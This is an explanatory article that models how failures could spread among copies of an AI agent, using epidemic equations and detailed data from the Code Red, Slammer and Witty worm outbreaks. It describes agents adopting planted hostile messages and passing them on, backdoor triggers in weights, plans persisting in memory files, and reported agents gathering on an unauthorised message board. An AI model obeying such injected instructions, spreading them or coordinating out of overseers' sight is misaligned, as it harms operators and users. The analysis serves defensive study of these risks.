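# How failures could spread among copies of an AI agent, studied through internet worm outbreaks

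## The basic model of spread, from worms to copied agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. *Parallels Between Biological and Computer Epidemics* (Chen, 2004) contrasts it with a virus, which attaches itself to an existing program or file. A worm is a standalone program that enters other computers through security holes in their software.

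An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, running in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, carries it out by running a command or sending a message, reads the result and continues. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. Copies are running instances of an agent that share the same weights. One company may run thousands of copies at once on separate tasks, and those copies may read each other's messages and files.

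Any copy can fail, either by following planted instructions or by finding and taking a forbidden shortcut by itself. If other copies read its output and do the same, the failure spreads much as a worm does, and the mathematics of worm outbreaks should describe it at least roughly.

The comparison between worms and copied agents depends on uniformity. Every machine that runs the same unpatched software has the same security flaw, so a worm that can enter one can enter all of them. Similarly, when agents share the same weights, a message that persuades one to take an unsafe action has a good chance of working on the next. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that 12 of 15 published designs for trading agents run on the GPT-4 family of models. A hostile message tuned to that family would have about the same chance of success almost every time it passed from one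 agent to another.

Agents are less predictable than unpatched machines, though, because an agent's response also depends on chance and on its context, which is all the text the model has as input at that moment. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the session as the unit that becomes infected. The same model can be healthy in one session and infected in another at the same time. Shared weights give all the copies the same weakness, but only some may fail because their contexts differ.

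### Growth without removal

Take N units, machines or agents, that all have the weakness. Some number I of them are infected: they show the failure and pass it on. The other N − I are susceptible. Each infected unit reaches c others per unit of time. A fraction s of those have the weakness, and each of these becomes infected with probability q. One infected unit therefore produces β = cqs new infections per unit of time, as long as nearly all the weak units it reaches are still healthy. Later on, a fraction I/N of them already has the infection, and contact with those changes nothing. The result is the susceptible-infected model:

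dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

The quantities have close counterparts in the two settings. The table includes the removal rate γ, which enters the model a little further on.

| Quantity | Worm | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contact rate, c | Addresses that one infected machine tries per hour | Other agents that take in one infected agent's output per hour |
| Susceptible share, s | Fraction of those addresses with the unpatched software | Fraction of those agents with the same weakness |
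| Adoption probability, q | Chance that the attack works on an unpatched machine | Chance that a weak agent takes up the failure and becomes a source itself |
| Removal rate, γ | Fraction of infected machines cleaned, patched or disconnected per hour | Fraction of infected agents reset, isolated or stopped per hour |

Wu and colleagues count a contact between agents only when one session imports what another session produced, so a shared folder that no agent opens adds nothing to c.

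The graph of I against time is S-shaped. Growth is exponential at first, while I/N is close to zero. It is fastest when half the weak units are infected, then slows because infected units mostly reach others that are already infected. The solution is I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1)e^(−βt)), where I₀ is the number infected at the start. Infections take about 4.4/β to rise from 10% to 90% of the weak units. If one unit in 100,000 is infected at the start, they take about 9.3/β to reach 10%, more than twice as long, so most of the outbreak's duration passes before an observer would see much of it. The Code Red worm of 2001 followed such a curve closely in its growth phase.

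### Removal, and whether it lasts

In practice people clean machines and stop agents. The equations for an epidemic with removal come from Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, who wanted to know whether an epidemic ends only when it has run out of people to infect. Their general theory lets infectiousness and removal vary over the course of an illness. The special case with constant rates is simpler. With S for the number of susceptible units and R for the number removed, it reads:

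dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Kermack and McKendrick counted both death and recovery as removal, and assumed that a single infection gives complete immunity. They showed that the number of infected people stops rising once the number of susceptible people falls to Nγ/β. Below that point, an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else, so the epidemic fades before every susceptible person has been infected. They compared the constant-rate curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906 and found a rough fit, but warned that none of their assumptions strictly held there.

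A patch gives a computer the same kind of lasting protection. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié use this susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model for epidemics on computer networks and treat patching as one form of removal.

Cleaning without patching is a different matter. Someone deletes the malicious program, the weakness stays, and the machine can catch the same thing again a week later. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White modelled this situation in 1991. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, place them among the first to apply epidemiological models to computer viruses. Kephart and White's equation adds one term to the susceptible-infected model:

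dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Their β was a rate per network link, which they multiplied by the average number of links to get the equivalent of cqs. Because cleaned machines become susceptible again, epidemiologists call this an SIS model. If β exceeds γ, the infection can settle at a plateau of N(1 − γ/β), where new infections and clean-ups balance. If β is smaller than γ, the infection dies out. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) illustrated both cases with simulations of 100 machines. When the infection rate was five times the clean-up rate, the virus spread until it reached a plateau, which is 80 machines by the formula. When the infection rate was 10% lower than the clean-up rate, the virus reached a few machines and died out.

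Kephart and White also had data from IBM, which had tracked virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses had appeared in a real incident on those PCs. Their follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), attributes this partly to viruses that fell below the threshold. The viruses that did spread took months or years to become widespread. People carried them on floppy disks, mostly within small circles, which kept the contact rate low. A worm contacts other machines by itself at machine speed, and agents that read and write messages all day could do something similar.

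For agents, the better default assumption seems to be that a recovered copy becomes susceptible again. Wang and Saxena argue that hostile messages exploit the ability to follow instructions, which makes agents useful and which no patch can remove. Defences lower the chance that an attack succeeds at each step, but not to zero. Wu and colleagues also assume that recovery doesn't bring permanent immunity.

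*AgentWorm* (2026) uses the SIS model to project an attack on 40,000 instances of the agent OpenClaw. In this projection, each infected instance reaches five peers per cycle, and operators clean 5% of infected instances per cycle. With the success rates measured in the paper, infection levels off at roughly 95 to 97% of the population. If operators clean half of the infected instances per cycle, it still levels off at between about 37 and 58%. *AgentWorm* concludes that frequent clean-up alone cannot prevent compromise on this scale, which is slightly too strong. By the same formula, the infection dies out once operators clean between two thirds and four fifths of infected instances per cycle. That would be very hard if a cycle lasts minutes but easy if it lasts a week.

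### The reproduction number and the doubling time

With a constant removal rate γ, a unit stays infected for 1/γ on average. During that time it produces cqs new infections per unit of time. Multiplying the two gives the basic reproduction number, the average number of units that one infected unit goes on to infect at the start of an outbreak:

R0 = cqs/γ

An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. Early on, while I is small compared with N, the equation for dI/dt reduces to dI/dt = (cqs − γ)I. The number infected then grows exponentially at the rate r = cqs − γ, doubling every ln 2 / r.

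Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents and half of them use a model with the weakness (N = 5,000, s = 0.5). Each infected agent reaches four others per hour (c = 4), an agent with the weakness adopts the failure with probability 0.2 (q = 0.2), and the operator stops a tenth of the infected agents per hour (γ = 0.1). Then cqs is 0.4 per hour, R0 is 4, r is 0.3 per hour and the doubling time is 2.3 hours. The number of infected agents grows from one to a thousand in about a day.

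The course of the outbreak afterwards depends on whether stopped agents come back with the weakness intact. If they do, the number infected levels off at about 3,750 of the 5,000 and stays there. If protection is lasting, the number infected peaks at about 2,000 and then falls to zero, by which time about 4,900 agents have been infected.

R0 does not measure how fast an outbreak grows. If contacts and clean-up both run ten times faster in this example, R0 is still 4, but the doubling time drops to 14 minutes. Anyone responding to an outbreak needs to know both R0 and the doubling time. The generation interval, which is the time between a unit becoming infected and infecting another, links the two. It averages 1/γ in the constant-rate model.

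R0 is also an average, so a single seed may not start a lasting outbreak. In the example, one infected agent has a one-in-four chance of starting none, because operators may stop it and its first few successors in time. Wang and Saxena calculate the odds for a simpler model that doesn't track time, in which a fixed number of agents read each message. They assume that a message succeeds with 10.7% of readers, the published rate for hostile instructions against the most resistant model in one benchmark. With ten readers per message, the reproduction number is just above 1, and a single seed has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With twenty readers, the chance is 85%. These estimates are high because an agent that obeys a message may not pass it on.

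Published values of R0 for agents are hard to compare because they can count infections over different periods. For the same attack, *AgentWorm* gives 2.0 to 4.2 when it ignores removal and counts new infections in one cycle, and 21 to 32 when it includes 5% clean-up per cycle and counts infections over the whole time an agent stays infected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced infections between agents in simulated groups of 30 and found that agents infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, as the equations predict. A few agents caused most of the infections, a pattern that epidemiologists call superspreading and that an average does not show.

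The equations so far assume that any unit is equally likely to reach any other. This is nearly true of a worm that picks addresses at random, but not of agents that each write to only a few others. White and colleagues found that such local exchange can slow growth from exponential to roughly linear. A few very well-connected units have the opposite effect. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold for any network. An infection dies out if the infection rate per link, divided by the removal rate, is below 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which units are linked. Well-connected units raise λ, which lowers the threshold, so even a weakly infectious failure can persist.

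Wu and colleagues make a similar adjustment for fleets that mix several models. Each entry in their matrix is the number of agents of one type that a single infected agent of another type will infect, and R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Nobody has measured such a matrix for a working fleet.

### What "infected" means for an agent

A machine is infected with a computer worm when the worm's code is running on it. An agent's failure can be on the agent's host, in the text the agent works from (its context and any stored memory), or in its weights. Whether a reset removes the failure depends on where it is and, if it is in text, on whether the agent has stored that text.

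Malicious code may sit on the host, the computer that runs the agent. This is an ordinary worm infection, even if an agent let it in. Starting a new agent session does not remove the code, so operators have to clean or rebuild the machine. They also have to revoke any passwords and access keys the code could have copied. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts this and detection among the measures that shorten an infection's active life.

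The failure may instead be an unsafe plan in the agent's text. In the simplest case, which Wu and colleagues model, the plan exists only in the context of the current session. The machine and the weights are unchanged, and the model continues the plan because the context presents it as work in progress. Closing the session removes the plan, and the next session starts without the plan but susceptible to it.

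Many agents, however, keep notes, memory files or startup instructions that a new session loads. A plan that gets into one of these outlives the session. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this is less likely when startup files cannot be altered. Removing a stored plan requires restoring the files as well as restarting the agent. Even then, the agent may pick the plan up again if it reads the same shared notes.

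Finally, the failure may be a trait in the model's weights. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared. A reset doesn't remove such a trait, because every new session loads the same weights, so the developer has to retrain the model or withdraw it. All copies have the trait from the moment they start, rather than picking it up from one another through conversation.

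The removal rate γ therefore depends on where the failure is stored. If an operator resets every session once an hour, γ is high for plans in context but zero for traits in the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends estimating spread separately for a temporary trigger, a lasting implant in stored text, and code that runs on the host.

### First cases and common causes

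The equations describe how an infection spreads after the first case, but not how that case arises. Someone releases a worm, whereas the first failure among agents may be an accident, which Wu and colleagues call a mutation. If a healthy agent goes wrong with probability p at each decision, and decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 100,000, a fleet has a 63% chance of producing a first case within 100,000 decisions and is almost certain to produce one within a million. Making agents less prone to such accidents reduces the number of outbreaks but does not change R0, so the outbreaks that do start can grow just as large.

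Many copies can also fail together without passing anything to one another, because they share a flaw in their weights, a faulty update or a false report that all of them read. This is called common-cause failure. In a simulated market that Wang and Saxena built, one fake headline led 400 trading agents to sell everything within a single decision cycle, and the market crashed in every run, though no agent had infected another. In such cases the number of failures jumps instead of doubling. The contact rate, R0 and the doubling time have no meaning there, and the mathematics of shared risk applies instead. Cutting the links between copies would stop a contagion, but it would not have stopped the agents from reacting to the headline. Common-cause failure and contagion can look alike from outside, particularly when the contagion is fast. Wu and colleagues raise this problem in discussing reports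 that OpenAI's agents had gathered on an unauthorised message board. The agents might have learned of the board from one another, from something in their common task inputs, or independently. Determining which requires a record of what each agent had read before it arrived.

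## Code Red in 2001 and how its growth curve was explained

Code Red fits the assumptions of the basic model better than most outbreaks. It picked its targets at random, and every machine it could infect had the same flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Researchers also recorded its growth from the first hours. The security company eEye disclosed the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later.

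The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. Its random number generator mistakenly started from the same values on every machine, so every copy tried the same lists of addresses in the same order. New copies mostly contacted machines that were already infected or immune. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a nearly identical second version began to spread, but each of its copies tried different addresses. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections per minute at the peak. At midnight UTC the worm stopped spreading, as its code required, and began flooding the White House website with traffic.

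The two versions of Code Red contacted other machines in the same way, but only the second usually reached new ones. A count of contacts can also overstate how far a failure could spread among agents if they all write to the same few recipients.

### Counting infections from unused addresses

Nobody could inspect every web server, so Moore and colleagues used network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses with equipment that records whatever arrives there. Hardly any legitimate traffic goes to an unused address, but a worm that picks addresses at random will hit the block in proportion to its size. The main telescope, at the University of California, San Diego, covered one in every 256 of the internet's 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) addresses. Two much smaller networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory supplied more data. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had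 sent web connection requests to at least two unused addresses.

A telescope detects an infected machine only when one of the machine's probes lands in the telescope's block of addresses. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Network Telescopes* how long this takes on average for a machine that probes ten addresses per second. The first probe reaches a telescope the size of San Diego's after 26 seconds. It takes 1.8 hours to reach a block of 65,536 addresses, the size of each Berkeley network, and 19 days to reach a block of 256. Anyone with a small telescope therefore sees an outbreak late and underestimates its size while it is growing.

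Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, worked out a correction. Suppose a telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses and each infected machine sends c probes per minute. The chance of noticing a given machine in a given minute is 1 − (1 − p)^c. If C(t) is the number of machines noticed by minute t, the number actually infected is about:

I(t) = [C(t + 1) − (1 − p)^c C(t)] / [1 − (1 − p)^c]

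In a simulated Code Red outbreak, a telescope covering 131,072 addresses gave a corrected count that followed the true curve closely until the last phase. With 16,384 addresses, the corrected count was very noisy because the correction also magnifies random error.

The July data have other weaknesses. At 16:30 UTC, close to the peak, a filter on a campus router cut off the main telescope to relieve congestion. Moore and colleagues then relied on sampled records from the router, which have a half-hour gap. Address counts can also differ from the number of infected machines. Many internet providers give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so one infected computer can appear several times. Between 2 and 16 August the telescope recorded two million infected addresses, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten minutes. Computers that share one public address, however, are counted as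 one. Moore and colleagues consider address counts unreliable over periods longer than 24 hours, so the total for 19 July is fairly reliable.

### Fitting the curve

Staniford (2001) posted a first model of the outbreak to a security mailing list less than eight hours after the worm stopped, and described it as "late night, hasty math". Staniford, Paxson and Weaver published the full version in 2002 in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* and called it the random constant spread model. It is the susceptible-infected model in different notation. K stands for cqs, here the number of new infections each infected machine causes per hour at the start of the outbreak, and T stands for the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. The model assumes that all infected machines search equally fast and that nobody patches, cleans or switches off a machine during the outbreak.

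Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the hourly number of probes that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service in the United States, and found K = 1.8. They used probes because their number rises in proportion to the total number of infected machines, whereas the number of different machines seen at one site lags behind, for the same reason that a small telescope is slow. Moore and colleagues fitted the equation to their telescope count and got K = 1.6. Both fits put the halfway point between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC.

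The second fit also predicts the height of the peak fairly well. New infections in this model peak at KN/4 per hour, which is 2,400 per minute for K = 1.6 and N = 360,000. The telescope recorded just over 2,000 per minute before the filter cut it off.

### From random probes to 1.8 infections per hour

The way the worm searched should explain the value of K. About 360,000 vulnerable machines were scattered over 2^32 addresses, so a random probe had a chance of about one in 11,900 of reaching one. That is the susceptible share, s. If each infected machine sent 358 probes per minute and the attack always worked on a vulnerable machine (q = 1), then:

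K = cqs = 358 × 60 × 1 × 360,000 / 2^32 ≈ 1.8 per hour

An infected machine would have needed about 33 minutes on average to find its next victim.

In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, however, Zou and colleagues worked backwards from K = 1.8 to get the figure of 358 rather than measuring it, so the calculation is circular. It gives the scanning rate that the growth curve requires, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the worm really scanned that fast.

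There are two ways to check K. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes per second from each infected machine, which would give K = 3.3. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) describes how the program worked. It ran 99 threads in parallel, and each thread tried one address and waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. If almost no address answers, each machine tries 4.7 addresses per second, and K is 1.4.

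The fitted value lies between the two estimates, and both gaps have plausible explanations. The higher estimate may be too high because a computer normally repeats a connection request that gets no reply, so a packet count may overstate how many different addresses a machine tried. The lower estimate rises to 1.8 if 455,000 machines were vulnerable instead of 360,000, which is possible because the telescope count is a lower bound and covers only machines that caught the worm. The scanning argument therefore gives K to within a factor of about two, but does not confirm its second digit.

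Code Red grew this fast even though almost none of its contacts reached a vulnerable machine. In a fleet of agents with the same weights, most contacts would reach an agent with the weakness. An agent that reached nine susceptible copies per hour, with an adoption probability of 0.2, would match Code Red's K of 1.8.

### Why one paper gives 23 minutes and another 37

With K = 1.8 per hour, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / 1.8 hours, or 23 minutes, and with K = 1.6 it doubles every 26 minutes. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which compares Code Red with Slammer, a worm that infected most of its targets within ten minutes, gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes.

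The discrepancy probably comes from a missing factor of ln 2. In a preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team estimated that each copy of Slammer initially infected seven machines per minute, and equated this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Sixty seconds divided by seven is 8.6 seconds, which is 1/K, the average time one copy takes to infect one other machine. The population doubles sooner, after ln 2 / K or 5.9 seconds, because the newly infected machines start infecting others in the meantime. For Code Red, with K = 1.6 per hour, 1/K is 37.5 minutes. This is close to the team's figure of 37 minutes, though the team did not show how it arrived at that figure.

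The July data favour the shorter doubling time. Moore and colleagues fitted a curve with about 120 infected machines at 11:00 UTC and 180,000 at 16:00. If the number had doubled only every 37 minutes, about 1,300 machines would have had to be infected by 11:00 to reach 180,000 by 16:00. The difference matters to anyone trying to respond, because infections that double every 37 minutes triple in an hour, whereas Code Red's grew five- to sixfold.

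### What the simple curve misses

In the random constant spread model, the number of infected machines can only rise and level off. But the probes that Dave Goldsmith and Ken Eichman recorded on two separate networks fell steadily from about 20:00 UTC until midnight, before the worm's programmed stop. Staniford and colleagues had concluded that the worm was close to saturation, meaning that it had found most of the servers it was going to find, which can explain why growth stopped but not why the probes declined.

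In their 2002 paper, Zou and colleagues proposed two causes. The first was that people responded by patching machines, setting up filters or disconnecting from the network, which removed both infected machines and healthy ones that the worm had yet to reach. Zou and colleagues read the telescope data as showing that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight. The second cause was congestion, which slowed the worm's scanning as it spread. Several hundred thousand machines were sending packets to random addresses, and according to a major router manufacturer, this filled the memory of some routers and made them restart.

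Their two-factor model extends the equations of Kermack and McKendrick. S, I and R are the susceptible, infectious and formerly infectious machines, as before. Q is the number of machines that people protect before the worm reaches them, and J = I + R is the number that have ever caught the worm:

dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t)SI − γI

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μSJ

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

S + I + R + Q = N

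Here β is a rate per pair of machines, so β₀N corresponds to cqs. The equation for Q has the same form as the equation for an infection, because news of the worm spreads as more people are hit. Few machines get protection at first, then many, then fewer as the unprotected ones run out. The last factor lowers β as infectious machines crowd the network, and the exponent η sets how strongly, so congestion has no effect when η = 0. If η and μ are both zero, the model becomes the ordinary SIR model, and if γ is also zero, it reduces to the simple curve.

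Zou and colleagues solved the equations for a million vulnerable machines, with β₀N = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μN = 0.06 and η = 3. These rates imply a reproduction number of 16 at the start. In the solution, the number of infectious machines rises, peaks and then falls, closely matching the average of Goldsmith's and Eichman's hourly source counts from noon to midnight UTC. Only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online had caught the worm by 19:00 UTC in the solution, so many more would have been at risk without the slowdown.

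The better fit is less impressive than it looks because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data, and with so many to adjust, they were likely to get a curve of roughly the right shape. The 60% figure also comes from the model, not from a count of vulnerable machines. If it is correct and the telescope detected nearly all infections, somewhat fewer than 600,000 vulnerable machines were online, well below the one million used in the equations.

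The fit also doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The number of infectious machines stops increasing when S falls to γ/β. If β stayed at its initial value, β₀, this would happen when only 6% of all machines were still susceptible. In the model, congestion has cut β to about a fifth of β₀ by the time 40% of machines are infectious, so the number peaks when 29% are still susceptible. The early peak therefore depends heavily on congestion, for which the evidence is indirect. Zou and colleagues cite router failures, but they note that researchers disagreed about whether the worm had disturbed routing across the internet. The evidence that people removed machines is stronger, although a machine that stopped scanning may only have been restarted or switched off.

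Neither cause matters much early on, when few people have heard of the worm and the network is not yet crowded. The simple equation is good enough then, and *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* uses it to detect an outbreak. The method, a Kalman filter, updates an estimate of the growth rate each time a new, noisy measurement arrives. It raises the alarm when the estimate settles at a positive value, since a burst of other traffic rarely keeps growing exponentially. In simulations of Code Red with monitors on about a million addresses, the filter could detect the worm when 1 to 2% of vulnerable machines were infected. At K = 1.8, the worm takes a little over two hours to spread from 2% to half of those machines.

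Chance also affected the timing. In 100 simulated outbreaks that each began with ten infected machines, the worm took between 200 and 258 minutes to reach 2% of its targets.

### Restarted machines and the return on 1 August

Code Red existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it. But the flaw remained, so the worm could soon infect the machine again. If 300,000 infected machines each sent 358 probes per minute, they would probe any given address about once every 40 minutes. Moore and colleagues report that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

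The two-factor model leaves out reinfection, because it assumes that removed machines never become susceptible again. Zou and colleagues rejected the SIS model, which allows reinfection, because they argued that people who clean a machine usually make it immune as well. Patching a machine does this, but restarting it does not. The difference matters little over one afternoon but a lot over several weeks. For agents, a restart is like closing one session while the other copies keep sending the same message.

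Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and resume on the 1st. Some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept spreading it in between, so there were still active copies when August began. The worm could return from these few copies because most of its targets were still vulnerable. The OpenAI agents' message board likewise came back after a wipe. In *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a discussion among network operators, one participant noted that patching was slow and predicted 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within a few hours of the restart. By midnight UTC on 1 August, the telescope had recorded about 275,000.

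Every day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines from those infected on 19 July to see whether they still had the flaw. Many no longer answered, so the percentages describe only those that did. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by about 1.5% per day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return. It was 32% when spreading resumed and then climbed to 64%. On 14 August, the share was 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with countries where English is not the main language.

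The second outbreak was slower. Staniford and colleagues fitted K at about 0.7, so infections doubled about every hour. Because K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, they inferred that fewer than 40% of the original number remained. The telescope and survey data suggest a much smaller drop. About two thirds of the machines that answered the survey still had the flaw, and 275,000 infections is 77% of the July total. By the scanning formula, 275,000 vulnerable machines should have given a K of about 1.4, so something other than patching seems to have halved the speed. One possible cause is filtering, since some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which lowers the contact rate without fixing any machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that patching alone could not contain such worms, and some of them later simulated filtering inside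 the network.

Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose sharply at around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, although companies do not usually switch off a working web server at night. Moore and colleagues suspect that these were office computers running IIS without the user's knowledge. If so, shutting them down each evening removed the worm, and they were reinfected the next day, as in the SIS model. The pattern is less clear after 4 August, when an unrelated worm called Code Red II began to use the same flaw. Code Red II survived restarts, and researchers could not distinguish the two worms in the telescope data.

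Code Red II shut itself down on 1 October as programmed, but the original worm came back every month and was still active in January 2002. It gained strength from one month to the next. Staniford and colleagues could not explain why, but they suggested that new vulnerable machines were being added, because a standard installation of Windows 2000 Server included IIS.

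## Slammer in 2003 and Witty in 2004, which outran human response

Slammer reached its peak in minutes, compared with about six hours for Code Red. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore and colleagues estimate that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and consider this a lower bound.

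Moore and colleagues first reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for Slammer, which is probably too long for the same reason as their 37 minutes for Code Red. They fitted a curve to data from DShield, which pools reports from intrusion detection systems. That curve has K = 6.7 per minute, which means a doubling time of 6.2 seconds.

Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, but many servers still lacked it. John Kristoff, then a university network operator, writes in *Remembering SQL Slammer* that one reason was that the patch caused problems on some production systems, and Microsoft issued and then withdrew later versions. Better patching would have slowed the worm, since K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, but perhaps not by enough. If owners had patched 90% of the 75,000 machines, K would have been 0.67 per minute, and the worm would still have spread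 from one machine to half of the unpatched machines in about 13 minutes.

### One packet and no reply

Code Red spread over TCP, the protocol that web servers use. Under TCP, a sender can send data only after the other machine has answered its connection request. Most addresses never answered, so the worm spent nearly all its time waiting. Moore and colleagues call such a worm latency-limited.

Slammer used UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. The whole worm fit into one 404-byte packet, and a vulnerable server became infected on receiving it. An infected machine could therefore run a short loop that sent packets to random addresses as fast as its network bandwidth allowed.

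A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 30,000 Slammer packets per second. Moore and colleagues observed a maximum of 26,000 per second from one machine and put the average in the early phase at about 4,000. Code Red needed about six probes per second from each infected machine to grow as it did. Slammer had roughly a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, but its average probe rate in the early phase was more than 600 times higher.

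The scanning formula that worked for Code Red gives a somewhat lower growth rate than the fitted curve:

K = cqs = 4,000 × 60 × 1 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 4.2 per minute

At the same scanning rate, reaching 6.7 per minute would have required about 120,000 vulnerable machines. That is possible, because 75,000 is a lower bound, but the average scanning rate of 4,000 is also approximate.

Agents would probably be latency-limited in most cases, because a model needs seconds or minutes to read a message and write the next one. A worm that carried its own AI model would also have to send far more than Slammer's 404 bytes. But an agent that posts one message to a channel with a thousand readers makes up to a thousand contacts while waiting only once, so slow agents can still have a high contact rate.

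### Why growth slowed after three minutes

After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were sending a total of more than 55 million packets per second, and the total stopped growing. Early on, each infected machine had averaged 4,000 packets per second, a rate at which 14,000 machines could have produced that total. If all 75,000 machines were infected by then, each was getting an average of only about 730 packets per second through.

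The network had no capacity for the missing packets. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers who analysed Slammer, pointed out on a network operators' mailing list that a single infected machine could often fill the link that connected its site to the internet (*looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*, 2004). Further infections behind the same link then added nothing to the worm's total scanning rate. Some networks also failed under the load.

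The susceptible-infected model assumes that every new infection adds the same number of contacts, so it no longer applies at this stage. If the total number of packets per second, A, is constant, the number of susceptible machines S falls at a rate that doesn't depend on how many are infected:

dS/dt = −(A / 2^32) S

At a total scanning rate of 55 million packets per second, a packet reaches any given address every 78 seconds on average. At that rate, the worm would infect 90% of the remaining vulnerable machines in about three minutes. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* includes the limit on network bandwidth in a full epidemic model, which reproduces Slammer's measured total scanning rate.

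By this calculation, the estimate of 90% within ten minutes is cautious. It is also inferred from the scanning rate, not from a count of infected machines. Mistakes in the worm's random number generator confined each copy to a limited cycle of addresses, so many copies never contacted the monitored networks, and Moore and colleagues could not tell when most machines became infected. The total scanning rate is more reliable because the copies' cycles together covered the address space evenly.

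Copies of an agent could run into a similar limit if they share a fixed quota of calls to the model. Once the quota is used up, infected copies compete with one another for calls, and further infections add few contacts. Healthy copies would also slow down or stop, much as Slammer's traffic cut off uninfected computers at the same site.

### Blocking the port

Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted Bank of America cash machines, an emergency call centre near Seattle and some airline flights. Kristoff recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines filled the external connection of the university where he worked.

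The worm sent all its packets to UDP port 1434, and operators soon found that they could block it by having routers discard everything sent to that port. The port carried traffic for one particular database service and little else of importance. Moore and colleagues call this the ideal case for filtering, and note that blocking the ports for web traffic or domain names might have done more harm than the worm.

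Even so, people needed time to work out what was happening. *Tracing where it started*, a backbone operator's message to the same mailing list, describes the steps. Staff saw traffic jump on both US coasts at once, used traffic records to rule out an attack from a single machine, blocked the port on several core routers, then contacted the customers with infected machines. *New worm/DOS/Level3 routing issues* (Bates, 2003), posted at 08:21 UTC, nearly three hours after the outbreak began, reports that a new filter had dropped 445,523 outgoing packets in about two minutes. That is roughly 3,700 per second, about as many as one infected machine sent on average in the early phase.

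Many sites had filters in place within an hour. The filters eased the load on the networks but came too late to prevent many infections. Moore and colleagues found that the worm had infected almost all the machines it could long before even the earliest filters were in place.

The constant traffic at least showed operators which machines were infected. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm could stop scanning after ten minutes and lie dormant on its hosts. Operators would then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

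After Slammer, Kristoff's university capped the UDP traffic that computers could send to other networks at 10 megabits per second on each 100-megabit router connection. Unlike an emergency filter, such a cap works from the first second of an outbreak and doesn't require anyone to recognise the worm.

### Witty and the limits of being rare

Moore and colleagues also warned that a worm as fast as Slammer could spread through much smaller populations, and estimated that it could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Witty spread through a small population on the evening of 19 March 2004, US time. It attacked firewall and intrusion detection products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), and like Slammer it needed only one UDP packet to infect a machine. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 machines and had reached most of them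 after 45 minutes. Mikko Hyppönen of the security company F-Secure argued in *Witty once more* (2004) that the true number was higher, because some machines crashed before anyone could observe them and others sat behind firewalls that hid their traffic.

With 12,000 vulnerable machines, only one random address in 358,000 leads to a victim. Against a worm as slow as Code Red, this would have been good protection. At six probes per second, infections would have doubled every 11 to 12 hours, and a single infected machine would have needed six and a half days to bring about the infection of half the population. Witty's hosts, however, sent 970 packets per second on average at the peak:

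K = 970 × 3,600 × 12,000 / 2^32 ≈ 10 per hour

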